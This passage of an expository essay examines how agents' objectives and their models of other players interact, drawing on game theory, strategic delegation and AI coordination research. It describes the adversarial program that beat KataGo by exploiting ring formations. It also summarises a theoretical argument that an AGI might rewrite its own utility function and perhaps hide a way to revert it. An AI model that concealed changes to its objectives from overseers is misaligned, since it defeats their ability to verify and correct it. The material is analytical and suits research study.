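Neyman (2026), in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, proves a related result for long interactions in which each action affects both present payoffs and the situation the players face later. Neyman considers errors in how much weight a player gives to earlier and later payoffs. In any finite two-player zero-sum game of this type, players can choose nearly optimal strategies so that a small change in those weights changes the strategies and the payoffs only slightly. These strategies may have to depend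 on past events, even where a player with exactly known preferences could ignore them.

The results are weaker when the players' interests partly coincide. If a game satisfies a condition on its long-run payoffs, for any small range of time preferences a single set of strategies is an approximate equilibrium throughout the range. Players in an approximate equilibrium may pass up small gains, like the agent that wouldn't abandon cooperation for 0.1. Neyman's theorems cover only errors in how time is weighted, so they give no guarantee when an objective omits something altogether.

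### Correct objectives and wrong forecasts

Cooperation over the spare parts could collapse even if both agents had correct objectives. If one agent merely believed that the other's designers had entered 3.1, it would expect the other to defect and would defect first. Correcting the first agent's objective would not help, because the error is in its belief about the other agent.

Ferguson, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Game-to-Real Gap*, study errors of this type. Each player knows its own costs but may be wrong about the other players or about how strongly the players influence each other. It computes the Nash equilibrium of the game it believes it is in and plays its part in that equilibrium. The "game-to-real gap" is the difference between its actual cost and the cost it predicted. Ferguson and colleagues prove that this gap can be arbitrarily large even when the players' disagreements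 are kept below a fixed limit, however small.

A game between two firms shows what this means. Let firm 1 invest x and firm 2 invest y, and let p, between 0 and 1, measure how much each firm's investment helps the other. Firm 1's payoff is

x · (1 + p · y) − x²/2

so its best investment is 1 + p · y. Firm 2's payoff has the same form, except that firm 1 believes the first number in the bracket is 1 when it is really 0.99. Firm 2 knows both numbers and plays the equilibrium of the true game.

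| p | Firm 1's investment | Payoff it predicts | Shortfall | Avoidable part of the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.013 | 0.00002 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 5,000 | 49.7 | 0.12 |

The same error of 0.01 produces a shortfall almost 4,000 times as large when the firms depend heavily on each other. But the payoffs are larger too, and the shortfall is never more than about 1% of the predicted payoff. The last column shows how much firm 1 would have gained by adjusting its own investment to what firm 2 actually did. Nearly all of the shortfall arises because firm 2 invested less than expected, and firm 1 would have suffered that loss even if it had adjusted. The shortfall measures how far a player's payoff falls below the prediction, so a large one does not imply that the error did much damage.

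### A less accurate prediction can pay better

Other agents can also change what makes a good prediction. *Strategic Decision Focused Learning* (Handina, Diao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a game ranger who predicts where elephants are and plans patrols against poachers who already know the elephants' locations.

Suppose there are 60 elephants in the north of a reserve and 40 in the south. The ranger patrols the north with probability c and otherwise patrols the south. The poachers know c and go where they expect to find more unprotected elephants, so the number exposed is the larger of 60(1 − c) and 40c. The best choice is c = 0.6, which exposes 24. A ranger who believes the numbers are 50 and 50 sets c at 0.5 and exposes 30. A ranger who believes they are 72 and 28 sets c at 0.72 and exposes fewer, 28.8, even though that belief is further from the truth.

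This mismatch between accuracy and payoff can also arise for a single decision-maker, although Handina and colleagues write that it has no counterpart there. Someone catching a train that leaves on time does better to believe that it leaves five minutes early than that it leaves two minutes late, even though the first belief is less accurate. But no false prediction works better for a lone decision-maker than the truth. Handina and colleagues prove that one can in some games, because others respond to the strategy that the false belief leads to, and the belief can then serve as a kind of commitment.

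In tests on wildlife conservation and infrastructure protection problems, predictors trained on the defender's eventual payoff did better than predictors trained for accuracy, even though their predictions were less accurate. Accuracy here is a stated objective that stands in for protecting the elephants, and it doesn't account for which mistakes the poachers can exploit. So the ranger failed because the designers gave the predictor a proxy, which left the ranger with a wrong idea of where the poachers would go.

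### Applicants who change their scores

In all of these games, the other players pursue their own interests. When people know the rule a system will use to judge them, they can also adapt to the rule itself. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt and colleagues formalised this problem in 2016 as "strategic classification". In their model, a decision-maker announces a rule for accepting or rejecting applicants. Each applicant sees the rule and decides whether changing the features it depends on is worth the effort or expense. The decision-maker then applies the rule.

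Suppose 100 businesses apply to a bank for a loan. Their honest scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and those with an honest score of at least 60 will repay. A loan is worth €1,000 to each applicant. It costs €100 to raise the score by one point through cosmetic changes to the accounts, which don't affect the chance of repayment. An applicant with honest score x will therefore pay to reach a cut-off t if

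100 · (t − x) ≤ 1,000

or in other words if it is at most 10 points short. With the cut-off at 60, the applicants between 50 and 60 all raise their scores to 60, and the bank makes about ten bad loans. It can avoid every one of them by moving the cut-off to 70, which only applicants with an honest score of at least 60 will pay to reach. But this has a price. The ten or so good applicants between 60 and 70 now have to spend about €500 each on cosmetic changes to get loans they deserved anyway.

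The bank might instead keep adjusting the cut-off to its most recent data. "Performative prediction", a more general theory that Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020, covers this. Handina and colleagues describe it as the case in which the act of prediction itself shifts the data. Write D(t) for the data that appear when the bank uses cut-off t, and L(t′; D(t)) for the number of mistakes that cut-off t′ would make on those data. A cut-off is stable if no other does better on the data it produces:

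L(t; D(t)) ≤ L(t′; D(t)) for every alternative t′

The best cut-off is the one for which L(t; D(t)) itself is smallest, and a stable cut-off need not be the best.

The bank's data from the first year contain a cluster of applicants at exactly 60, all of whom failed to repay. The bank raises the cut-off to 61, and a new cluster forms there, made up of applicants with honest scores between 51 and 61. Nine in ten of them are bad risks, so the bank keeps raising the cut-off until it reaches 65. The cluster then contains about five good applicants and five bad ones, and the bank would gain nothing by rejecting them all. It stops there, with five bad loans a year, because it has no evidence in its data that a cut-off of 70 would produce none.

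The bank had the right objective, to lend to those who will repay, but it wrongly treated the applicants' scores as fixed. A bank that told its system to maximise its borrowers' average score would have a worse problem, because better forecasts of other agents don't correct an objective that rewards the wrong thing. Even if the system predicted exactly how applicants would change their accounts, it would still count the changes as improvements, as the purchasing agent did with Ashby's price cut.

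Such responses can also benefit the principal. If the cheapest way to gain a point were to pay off old debts, the applicants between 50 and 60 would become good risks, and the bank would have ten more sound customers at its original cut-off. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (Naggita, 2026) studies how to design rules that discourage gaming and encourage real improvement. It also points out that people act on what they believe about a system. Keeping a rule secret may therefore change how people try to satisfy it without stopping them from trying.

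### Preparing for the worst response

A designer who doesn't know how others will react can prepare for a range of reactions. Zhao, Trott and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Play General-Sum Games Against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents*, choose a policy π for the principal that does best against the least favourable response r in a set X(π) of plausible ones:

max over π of min over r in X(π) of U(π, r)

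The bank could use this if it didn't know whether a point costs applicants €100 or €200. At €200 they can gain at most 5 points, so a cut-off of 70 would turn away five good applicants. A cut-off of 65 would make no mistakes at €200 but would lead to five bad loans at €100. A cut-off of 67.5 makes two or three mistakes in either case, so it has the best worst case.

Zhao and colleagues account for responses from agents who make mistakes or whose interests differ somewhat from the designer's estimate. In a simulated economy, they trained a tax policy that raised welfare by up to 15%, even with types of imperfectly rational taxpayers that were absent from its training. The taxpayers were learning programs, so the figure doesn't apply to real tax systems. The method also takes U as given. It protects a principal who is unsure about other people, but if U omits something the principal cares about,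 the policy will reliably achieve the wrong objective.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

Designers often use self-play, in which the system learns by playing against copies of itself, instead of writing down a model of other agents. The system's predictions about other agents then depend on which ones it trained against.

KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, learned in this way. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat it. The opponent practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position. Training the opponent took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players.

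The adversarial program won by leading KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring, although human amateurs could beat the adversarial program itself. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the method from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program.

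KataGo's objective was to win under the rules it was configured to use, which is what its users wanted. Optimising this objective further helped, though slowly. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, the opponent's success rate fell to 72% over 50 games, but a single move could then take more than an hour on a high-end home computer. In theory, an idealised form of self-play leads to a Nash equilibrium, and in a two-player zero-sum game no opponent can exploit an equilibrium strategy. Real self-play stops well short of that, and KataGo had evidently learned too little about rings from its own games.

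KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether this and two other defences worked. A version of KataGo trained on such positions never lost to the original opponent, but it lost 92% of games after that opponent had trained further against it. The researchers then alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. The final defender still lost 90% of games to a newly trained attacker, although this fell to 42% with a much deeper search of 65,536 positions per move. A version with a different type of neural network had the same weakness.

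Training KataGo against such opponents did not cure its weakness. Each defender learned to handle the attacks it had seen but lost to slight variations that humans find no harder. Unfamiliar opponents were therefore probably not the only problem. The program seems to have modelled both its opponents and ring-shaped groups poorly, and neither fault lies in the objective.

### Self-play agents that cook with people

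In a zero-sum game, a player who expects a perfect opponent usually benefits when the opponent makes mistakes. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, contrast this with games in which all players share the same reward. In their competitive example, the agent expects a payoff of 3 but gets 7 because the human makes a mistake. In their cooperative example, the agent expects 8 because it assumes the human will choose the best option for both, but the human makes a mistake and the agent gets 1.

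Researchers tested AI agents in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and deliver it. Both receive 20 points for every soup. Agents trained by self-play did very well with each other and much worse with a program that imitated human players. The agents had developed rigid habits. In one kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one and stood waiting for soup there while their partner filled the other.

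Carroll and colleagues then trained agents alongside a simple imitation of human play, and tested all the agents with 60 human partners recruited online. The agents trained with the imitation scored better than the self-play agents in three of five kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. The overall difference was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation, probably because people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits. Every agent was working for the same points as its human partner, so in 2019 it seemed that only the agents' expectations of their partners could explain the difference.

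Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, suspected that self-play agents fail with new partners because a partner's slightly different timing puts them in situations they never encountered in training. To test this, they started some training games from situations that arise when agents with different training play together, but still let each agent play only with itself.

| Kitchen | Ordinary training: with itself | Ordinary training: with other agents | Varied starts: with itself | Varied starts: with other agents |
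|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |

These agents had learned nothing about anyone else's habits, yet they did far better with strangers. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the failures are largely due to unfamiliar situations. That is clearly right for Forced Coordination, where the gap almost disappears, but in Coordination Ring 71 points of the original 118-point gap remain. They tested only pairs of AI agents, so their results don't show how much of the difficulty with people has the same cause.

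Later methods have improved results with people by making training partners more varied. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) compared four agents in a study with 25 users and found that only the agent trained on a deliberately varied set of conventions beat the average score with an expert human partner, by a barely significant margin (p = 0.045). *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) also reports better teamwork with people after training with varied and imperfect partners. But teams of a person and an AI still generally scored lower than teams of two AIs, which the paper attributes to differences in people's experience of the game. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies the kitchens as well as the partners. In 100 new kitchens, agents trained in a single kitchen failed, while agents trained with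 both kinds of variety did best.

### Planning around human habits in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players move at the same time and have reasons both to help and to betray each other. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they have to guess each other's intentions from the moves alone.

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) describes a planner that seeks a high score while staying close to human play. It first trains a policy τ to imitate human games. It then chooses a policy π that maximises

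E[u(a)] − λ · KL(π ‖ τ)

where u(a) is the value of move a, and λ sets the strength of the penalty for departing from human play. If the other players' behaviour is held fixed, the solution is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(u(a)/λ)

Suppose 90% of people would choose move A and 10% move B, although B is worth 0.1 more. With λ = 0.1, the planner chooses B 23% of the time. With λ = 0.001, it almost always chooses B, and human habits affect its choice only between moves of nearly equal value. The planner applies the same method to the other players, so it expects them to play sensibly but still like humans. At λ = 0.1, it predicted people's moves as accurately as the imitation policy did and scored much higher when playing against that policy.

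Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) combined this kind of planning with self-play in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. Their agents entered a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Two versions had higher average scores than every other participant who played more than two games, and they came first and third in a ranking by Elo, the rating system used in chess.

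Unlike a reward model, the score in Diplomacy has no errors to guard against, so the KL penalty is there to keep the agent's expectations of other players realistic. Nobody who enters a Diplomacy tournament cares about resembling the average player, so the penalty moves the agent's objective away from what its principal wants. The tournament results suggest that the agent can still play very well by its principal's standard.

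### Which failures belong to the objective

Sorted by cause, the cases fall out as follows:

| Case | Objective | Model of others | What prevents the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared spare parts, 3.1 for 2.9 | Wrong | Right | The correct payoff |
| Ashby's price cut | Wrong | None needed | An objective that includes the cost of delays |
| Two investing firms | Right | Wrong | A correct forecast of the other firm |
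| Ranger with an accuracy-trained predictor | Wrong | Wrong | Training on the ranger's payoff |
| Bank with a cut-off of 60 | Right | Wrong | A cut-off that allows for cosmetic changes |
| KataGo | Right | Wrong, along with its reading of rings | No tested defence |
| Self-play cooks in Overcooked | Right | Wrong, along with gaps in experience | More varied training |

The human-regularised Diplomacy agents are absent because they are a success, and one that came from a better model of other players.

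The large experiments therefore don't test P4, even though people often cite the Go result as a warning about optimisation. A machine that maximised its principal's true utility function, but had learned from the same games, would have lost the same rings of stones. Support for P4 comes from the smaller cases, in which somebody knows about a flawed objective and has a reason to act on it. Those cases establish that responses can turn a small flaw into a large loss, but not that they usually do, because the bank's applicants might have paid off their debts, and a supplier facing a buyer who cares only about price might have charged less.

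## When an objective that differs from the principal's preferences is an advantage

In some games, a principal can earn more through an agent whose objective differs from the principal's own preferences, because the other players adjust to that agent in ways that benefit the principal. This contrasts with P4, according to which other agents' responses make the faults of a stated objective worse.

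### Commitment

The idea goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling's 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. In one example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants to pay only $16,000. He makes a binding bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, he would gain $3,000 without the bet but lose $2,000 with it, so he will refuse. A seller who knows about the bet and has no better offer has to accept $16,000.

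Schelling calls such a move a commitment. The bet can only cost the buyer money, yet he benefits because it changes what the seller expects him to do. Hiring an agent with different interests can have the same effect. Schelling's example is an insurance company, which can threaten to go to court more credibly than a private driver because it has a reputation to protect in later cases.

### A duopoly with a sales bonus

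In the 1980s John Vickers, and later Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd, applied this reasoning to firms whose owners hire managers. They found that an owner can sometimes make more profit by rewarding the manager for something other than profit. Economists call this strategic delegation.

Suppose two firms sell the same product, and each owner uses a software agent to decide how much to produce. If the firms produce q₁ and q₂ units, the price exceeds the unit cost by 12 − q₁ − q₂. Each owner cares only about profit, which is this margin multiplied by the firm's own output.

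If both agents maximise profit, firm 1's best response to its rival's output is (12 − q₂)/2, and firm 2's is (12 − q₁)/2. Solving the two equations together, each firm produces 4 units. The margin is then 4, and each owner earns 16.

Now suppose the first owner adds a bonus of 3 per unit sold to its agent's objective. The bonus is only a number in the agent's score, so it costs the owner nothing. The agent now maximises (15 − q₁ − q₂) · q₁, and its best response rises to (15 − q₂)/2. The rival expects a larger output from firm 1 and cuts its own. In the new equilibrium, firm 1 produces 6 units, firm 2 produces 3, and the margin is 3. The first owner earns 18 and the rival earns 9.

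The second owner can do the same. If the bonuses are b₁ and b₂, the first owner's profit is

(12 − b₁ − b₂) · (12 + 2b₁ − b₂) / 9

which is highest when b₁ = (12 − b₂)/4. This gives the bonus of 3 when the rival has none. When both owners choose their best bonus, each chooses 2.4. Each firm then produces 4.8 units and each owner earns 11.52, less than the 16 they would earn with two faithful agents. Neither can improve matters alone, because an owner who dropped the bonus while the rival kept it would earn only 10.24. The customers gain, since they get more of the product at a lower price.

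The bonus can also be accidental. If the rival's agent is faithful and knows about the error, a designer who mistakenly overstated the value of each sale by any amount between 0 and 6 would leave the first owner better off than one who got it exactly right. This is a counterexample to P4 as a general rule. It also shows that P5 can fail in a game even for a machine that maximises its principal's true utility function, because the rival responds to that machine by producing more.

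### Why the rival has to believe it

The first owner gains only because the rival produces less, and the rival will do that only if it believes the first firm's agent has the bonus. The table shows what happens when that belief is right or wrong, assuming that the first firm's agent correctly predicts the rival's output.

| First agent's objective | What the rival believes | Outputs | First owner's profit |
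|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | Profit | 4 and 4 | 16 |
| Profit plus bonus | Profit plus bonus | 6 and 3 | 18 |
| Profit plus bonus | Profit | 5.5 and 4 | 13.75 |
| Profit | Profit plus bonus | 4.5 and 3 | 20.25 |

A bonus that the rival doesn't know about costs the owner 2.25. But once the rival believes in the bonus, the owner would earn the most by secretly removing it. A rival that understands this has little reason to trust an announcement, so the owner has to prove what the objective is and that it won't change.

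Such proof might be easier with software than with human managers, because an owner can publish code. But a published objective is informative only if it predicts what the agent does. If a model learned its behaviour from training on scores, the stated objective may not predict that behaviour well, as the tests of current models showed.

There are exceptions when players move in turn. Suppose a supplier makes the manufacturer's agent a single, final offer for a part worth €10 to the manufacturer. If the supplier expects the agent to refuse anything above €6, and can still make a profit at that price, it will ask for €6. The manufacturer then has no reason to change the agent's objective secretly, since the agent never has to refuse a price between €6 and €10. The supplier's belief can therefore be correct and stable even if the supplier can't inspect the agent. However, the belief that the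 agent will accept €9.99 can also be correct and stable, and the game doesn't determine which belief the supplier starts with.

### When the effect reverses

The sales bonus worked because the rival's best response to more output was to produce less. Economists call such choices strategic substitutes. Choices are strategic complements when the best response to a rival's move is to move in the same direction, as is often the case with prices. In *Delegation with complements and substitutes*, Potters and Yang (2019) summarise the theory's prediction that principals give their agents more competitive objectives than their own when choices are substitutes, and more cooperative ones when they are complements. Researchers have applied the theory to subjects including political competition and climate policy.

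A second market shows the reversal. The two firms now choose prices, which exceed unit cost by p₁ and p₂. Within a moderate range of prices, firm 1 sells 4 − p₁ + p₂ units and firm 2 sells 4 − p₂ + p₁. The second agent always maximises profit.

| First agent's objective | Prices above cost | First owner's profit | Second owner's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 4 and 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Profit plus a bonus of 3 per unit sold | 2 and 3 | 10 | 9 |
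| Profit minus a penalty of 3 per unit sold | 6 and 5 | 18 | 25 |

The bonus that earned the first owner 2 extra in the earlier market costs the owner 6 here, because it makes the agent cut its price and the rival follows. A penalty on sales instead makes the agent charge more, and the rival raises its price too. If both owners choose their best penalty, which is 4, prices rise to 8 above cost and each owner earns 32. This time the owners' gain comes from customers, who pay the higher prices.

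An owner therefore has to know what kind of competition it faces before it can choose a useful distortion. Even then, the advantage isn't robust, because the distortion can become a handicap when circumstances change. If the rival in the first market went out of business, an agent with the bonus of 3 would produce 7.5 units and earn its owner 33.75, while a faithful agent would produce 6 and earn 36.

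### The evolution of preferences

Selection can produce an advantageous objective without anyone designing it. *Evolution of Preferences*, a 2007 paper by the economists Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya, models this process. People meet in pairs and play a game according to their own preferences, but their success depends on the game's true payoffs, so preferences that lead to higher true payoffs become more common.

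Consider a game in which two agents can cooperate or defect. Each gets 99 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 100 and the other gets 0. An agent that cares about these payoffs always defects, since defecting earns it 1 more whatever the other does. In a population of such agents, each gets 1.

If a few agents with no preference between any of the outcomes join the population, they are free to cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else. If they can recognise one another, they get 99 when they meet and never do worse than the rest, so they spread. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya prove that when players can observe each other's preferences, any stable outcome must be efficient, which in this game means mutual cooperation. A stable outcome must instead be a Nash equilibrium of the true game if players can't observe preferences, so here everyone defects.

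For outcomes in which players don't randomise, these conclusions mostly hold when observation is almost perfect or almost absent. The exception is that an inefficient equilibrium that is stable without observation may become unstable if there is even a tiny chance of observation.

The evolutionary result is much more encouraging than the duopoly result, where visible objectives left both owners worse off. This is partly because the owners could add only a fixed bonus per unit, while the evolutionary model allows every possible preference, including ones that let agents treat partners differently. The evolutionary result also concerns what survives in the long run, so it offers no guarantee to an owner who has to choose an objective today.

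### Machines that rewrite their own objectives

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) applies similar reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical machine with broad abilities like a person's. AI theorists usually expect an AGI to protect its objective. For example, a machine designed to maximise paperclips would evaluate any change to that objective by how many paperclips would result. Miller and colleagues argue that an AGI may still change its objective to improve how others treat it.

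They give three conditions. The machine must expect the change to bring better results by its old utility function. It must care how other agents will deal with it. And those agents must be able to observe the utility function at least partly.

Miller and colleagues argue that a machine may have reason to change its utility function, and not only its behaviour, because other agents may respond to the function itself. In their example, a villain with a device that reads utility functions threatens to destroy everything the machine values unless it adopts a different function. The machine cannot satisfy the villain by changing only its behaviour. This is their reply to the objection that a machine could adopt any new behaviour that is better by its old function and still keep that function.

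Blackmail shows both the benefit and the risk. Suppose a machine would lose 10 by giving in to a threat and 30 if the threat were carried out. The machine would give in, so a blackmailer gains by threatening it. If it adds a penalty of 25 for giving in, it will refuse, because 10 + 25 is more than 30. A blackmailer who knows this has nothing to gain from a threat. But one who doesn't know or believe it may carry out the threat, and the machine then loses 30 instead of 10.

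Miller and colleagues expect the pressure to depend on the competition. A machine far more powerful than everyone else can ignore what others think of its objective. One that faces a few powerful rivals will probably adjust it somewhat. If many equally capable machines compete for survival, nearly all might end up with almost the same objective, one suited to influencing each other. This is a theoretical argument about machines that don't exist yet, and it assumes they can alter themselves precisely and prove to others that they have done so. In the paper's opening story, even the machine can't rule out that it once hid a mechanism for switching back to its old objective.

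Such changes wouldn't necessarily help a principal either. The machine evaluates them by its current objective, and if that objective omits something the principal cares about, a better bargaining position only helps the machine pursue that incomplete objective. In the duopoly, by contrast, the owner chose the bonus to increase their own profit.

### Delegation games

So far, we have considered a single principal with an unusual agent. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies games in which every principal has an agent and only the agents act. A delegation game consists of the agents' available strategies and objectives, and the principals' utility functions.

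In their example, two self-driving cars can each take the motorway or a road along the beach. A car scores 6 for the motorway and 2 for the beach road. If both cars take the same road, congestion lowers each car's score by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. Suppose the passengers have their own values for the outcomes, shown in the last column. The first number in each pair is for the first car or its passenger.

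| First car | Second car | Cars' scores | Passengers' payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | Motorway | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Motorway | Beach | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Beach | Motorway | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Beach | Beach | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Each car scores higher on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it, and the passengers get payoffs of 2 and 3 when they could have had 4 and 6.

Sourbut and colleagues distinguish a control problem from a cooperation problem. The control problem is that the first car ignores its passenger's liking for the beach. The cooperation problem is that the cars scored only 6 points between them, when they could have scored 8 by taking different roads. Solving either problem would help. If the cars always took different roads, the passengers would get either 3 and 3 or 4 and 6. If the first car had its passenger's preferences, it would take the beach road and bring about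 the best outcome. The second passenger would then get 6 instead of 3, even though only the first car had changed.

### Measures of alignment and capability

To compare an agent's objective with its principal's utility function, Sourbut and colleagues first put the two on a common scale, because the zero and the unit of a utility function are arbitrary. They subtract a constant, such as the average over all outcomes, and divide by the function's overall size m. If û′ and u′ are the rescaled functions of the principal and the agent, the agent's individual alignment is

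IA = 1 − ½ · m(û′ − u′)

Alignment is 1 when the two have identical preferences and 0 when they have opposite ones. With the scaling that Sourbut and colleagues use in their experiments, the first car's alignment is 0.24 and the second's is 0.90.

Individual capability measures how well an agent pursues its own objective, whatever that is. Given what the other agents do, the agent has a lowest and a highest possible score, and its capability is how far it gets from the lowest to the highest, as a fraction. For example, when the second car takes the motorway, the first can score between 2 and 3. If the first car took the motorway 80% of the time, it would score 2.8 on average, so its capability in that case would be 0.8.

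Both ideas also have a collective version. Collective alignment measures how similar the agents' objectives are to each other, and for the two cars it is 0.35. Collective capability measures where the agents' total score falls between that of their worst equilibrium and the best they could reach together. It is 0 if both cars take the motorway and 1 if they always split up. Sourbut and colleagues prove that any one of these measures can take any value while the others stay fixed, so improving one does not necessarily improve the others.

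### The welfare bound

The main theorem limits how far the principals' average payoff W can fall below the best possible average W*:

W* − W ≤ (4K/n) · Σ m̂(i) · (1 − IA(i)) + r* · [(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC) · (w* − w₀)] + R

The first term is the loss from misalignment. There are n principals, m̂(i) is the size of principal i's utility function, and K is a constant that depends on how one measures size. The bracket measures the agents' failures by their own standard. In it, w₀ is their average score in their worst Nash equilibrium, w_ε is the lowest score their individual mistakes could lead to, w* is the best they could achieve, and CC is their collective capability. The factor r* converts the agents' units into the principals'.

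The remainder R depends on how much weight each principal gets, which Sourbut (2024) discusses as calibration in *Cooperation and Alignment in Delegation Games*. Suppose plan X is worth 2 to one principal and 10 to another, and plan Y is worth 4 and 1. X has the higher total. But if the first agent's objective is its principal's utility function multiplied by ten, the agents' total is 30 for X and 41 for Y, so agents that cooperate perfectly to maximise their total choose Y. Both agents are perfectly aligned, since multiplying by ten changes no preference. Y is still Pareto-optimal, meaning that no change could benefit one principal without harming the other, but it is worth less than X to the two principals combined.

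The bound can be too loose to be useful. In the car example, the passengers' average payoff is 2.5 below the best possible. Even with the smallest valid K, the theorem guarantees only that the shortfall is at most 3.9, but the worst outcome is only 3.5 below the best. Sourbut reports that some simulated games came close to the bound. According to the paper, the bound becomes looser in larger games and when alignment or capability is low.

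Sourbut and colleagues also measured the principals' welfare directly in randomly generated games with about ten outcomes. They varied one measure at a time and kept the others at 0.9. Welfare rose with each measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attribute to how easy it is to coordinate in such small games. They also found alignment much easier to estimate from limited observations, because estimating capability requires knowing what the agents could have achieved, which their behaviour may never reveal.

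### Why aligning each agent is not enough

Sourbut and colleagues prove that principals can lose nearly the whole range between the best and worst payoffs even when each agent is individually capable and perfectly aligned with its principal. This happens in some games with two players, two actions and only one Nash equilibrium. In the game with payoffs of 99 and 1, for example, two faithful agents both defect, and each principal gets 1 instead of 99.

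If both designers added 2 points for cooperating to their agents' objectives, each agent would score more by cooperating whatever the other did. Both principals would then get 99, far more than if both agents were faithful to their principals' preferences. Each principal would still be tempted to switch to a faithful agent and get 100, so they would need some way to hold each other to the altered objectives.

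Making the agents' objectives more similar to each other doesn't guarantee a good result either. Sourbut and colleagues describe a family of games in which, as the number of actions grows, collective alignment approaches 1 but the loss in the only equilibrium approaches the maximum possible. The agents also need some means of cooperating, such as communication, enforceable commitments or shared norms.

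The bound is consistent with the duopoly, where a less aligned agent earned its owner more, because the theorem concerns the average over all principals. The sales bonus raised the first owner's profit by 2 but lowered the second's by 7, so their combined profit fell from 32 to 27. Sourbut and colleagues also don't focus on how principals respond to each other's choice of agent, which is the main subject of strategic delegation. Their result is therefore more useful to someone who cares about everyone, such as a regulator, than to an owner seeking an advantage over a rival.

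### Mistakes in choosing an agent and mistakes in play

An agent with a somewhat wrong objective may still do better than people acting for themselves, because people make mistakes too. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues study this with an evolutionary model in *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma* (2024). In a collective-risk dilemma, members of a group decide over several rounds how much to contribute to a common target. If the group misses the target, everyone risks losing what they kept.

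The model includes two kinds of mistake. People who delegate may choose or program the wrong agent, which then carries out its strategy perfectly. People who play for themselves may make a mistake in any round. Both kinds reduce the group's chance of success, but mistakes in choosing or programming an agent do less harm. If people can choose whether to delegate, the model favours delegation in the long run.

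One possible reason is that delegation leaves people fewer chances to make a mistake. Suppose six people play ten rounds, and each decision has a 1% chance of error. If they play for themselves, they make 60 decisions, and the chance that all of them are correct is about 55%. If each person only chooses an agent, they make six decisions, and that chance is about 94%. But a mistake in choosing an agent affects all ten rounds.

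The result depends on agents executing their strategies perfectly. An agent that also makes mistakes during the game would lose some or all of this advantage. Still, the model gives a reason to doubt P5 for people acting for themselves, because having the right preferences doesn't help much if they often fail to act on them.

### When a misaligned agent is worth using

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) consider when it makes sense to hand a decision to an agent despite doubts about its objective. They weigh how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its objective matches the principal's, and its "reach", meaning the options and situations it has access to.

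A principal who would let an agent make any decision must trust its estimates completely if the two have the same objective. Whenever she learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least t, she must expect the same. If their objectives may differ, the requirement is close to perfect alignment. Once she knew the agent's beliefs and objective, she would have to agree with it about every choice on which she had a definite preference. Otherwise, under some assumptions about which choices are possible, there would be a decision that she should make herself.

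The requirement is much weaker for a limited set of decisions. In one of their examples, a principal thinks the chance of rain is 50%. The agent's estimate will be either 60% or 40%, and she is certain that it will rain if the estimate is 60% and stay dry if it is 40%. She can decide whether to accept a bet that costs x and pays 1 if it rains, or delegate that decision to the agent. When x is 0.5, her expected gain from deciding herself is zero, but the agent accepts only when it is going to rain, so delegating gains her 0.25 on average. Delegating doesn't make her worse off at any value of x. When x is 0.9, the agent refuses even when it is going to rain, which she would consider a mistake if she knew its estimate, but she wouldn't have accepted that bet on her own either.

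Access to more options can also outweigh misalignment. Herrmann and colleagues describe Alice, who can open boxes with uncertain contents, and Bob, who has the same beliefs and preferences but can open two more boxes. Each faces one box at random and opens it only if its average value isn't negative.

| Box | Possible values | Average value | Available to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6, 3, 9 | 2 | Both |
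| 2 | −8, −4, 12 | 0 | Both |
| 3 | −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | Both |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | Bob only |
| 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | Bob only |

Herrmann and colleagues score each person by the expected loss from wrong decisions minus the expected gain from right ones, so lower is better. Alice scores −0.11 and Bob scores −1.57. They conclude that Alice should delegate to Bob even if he charges a fee, as long as the fee is less than the difference between their scores, 1.46.

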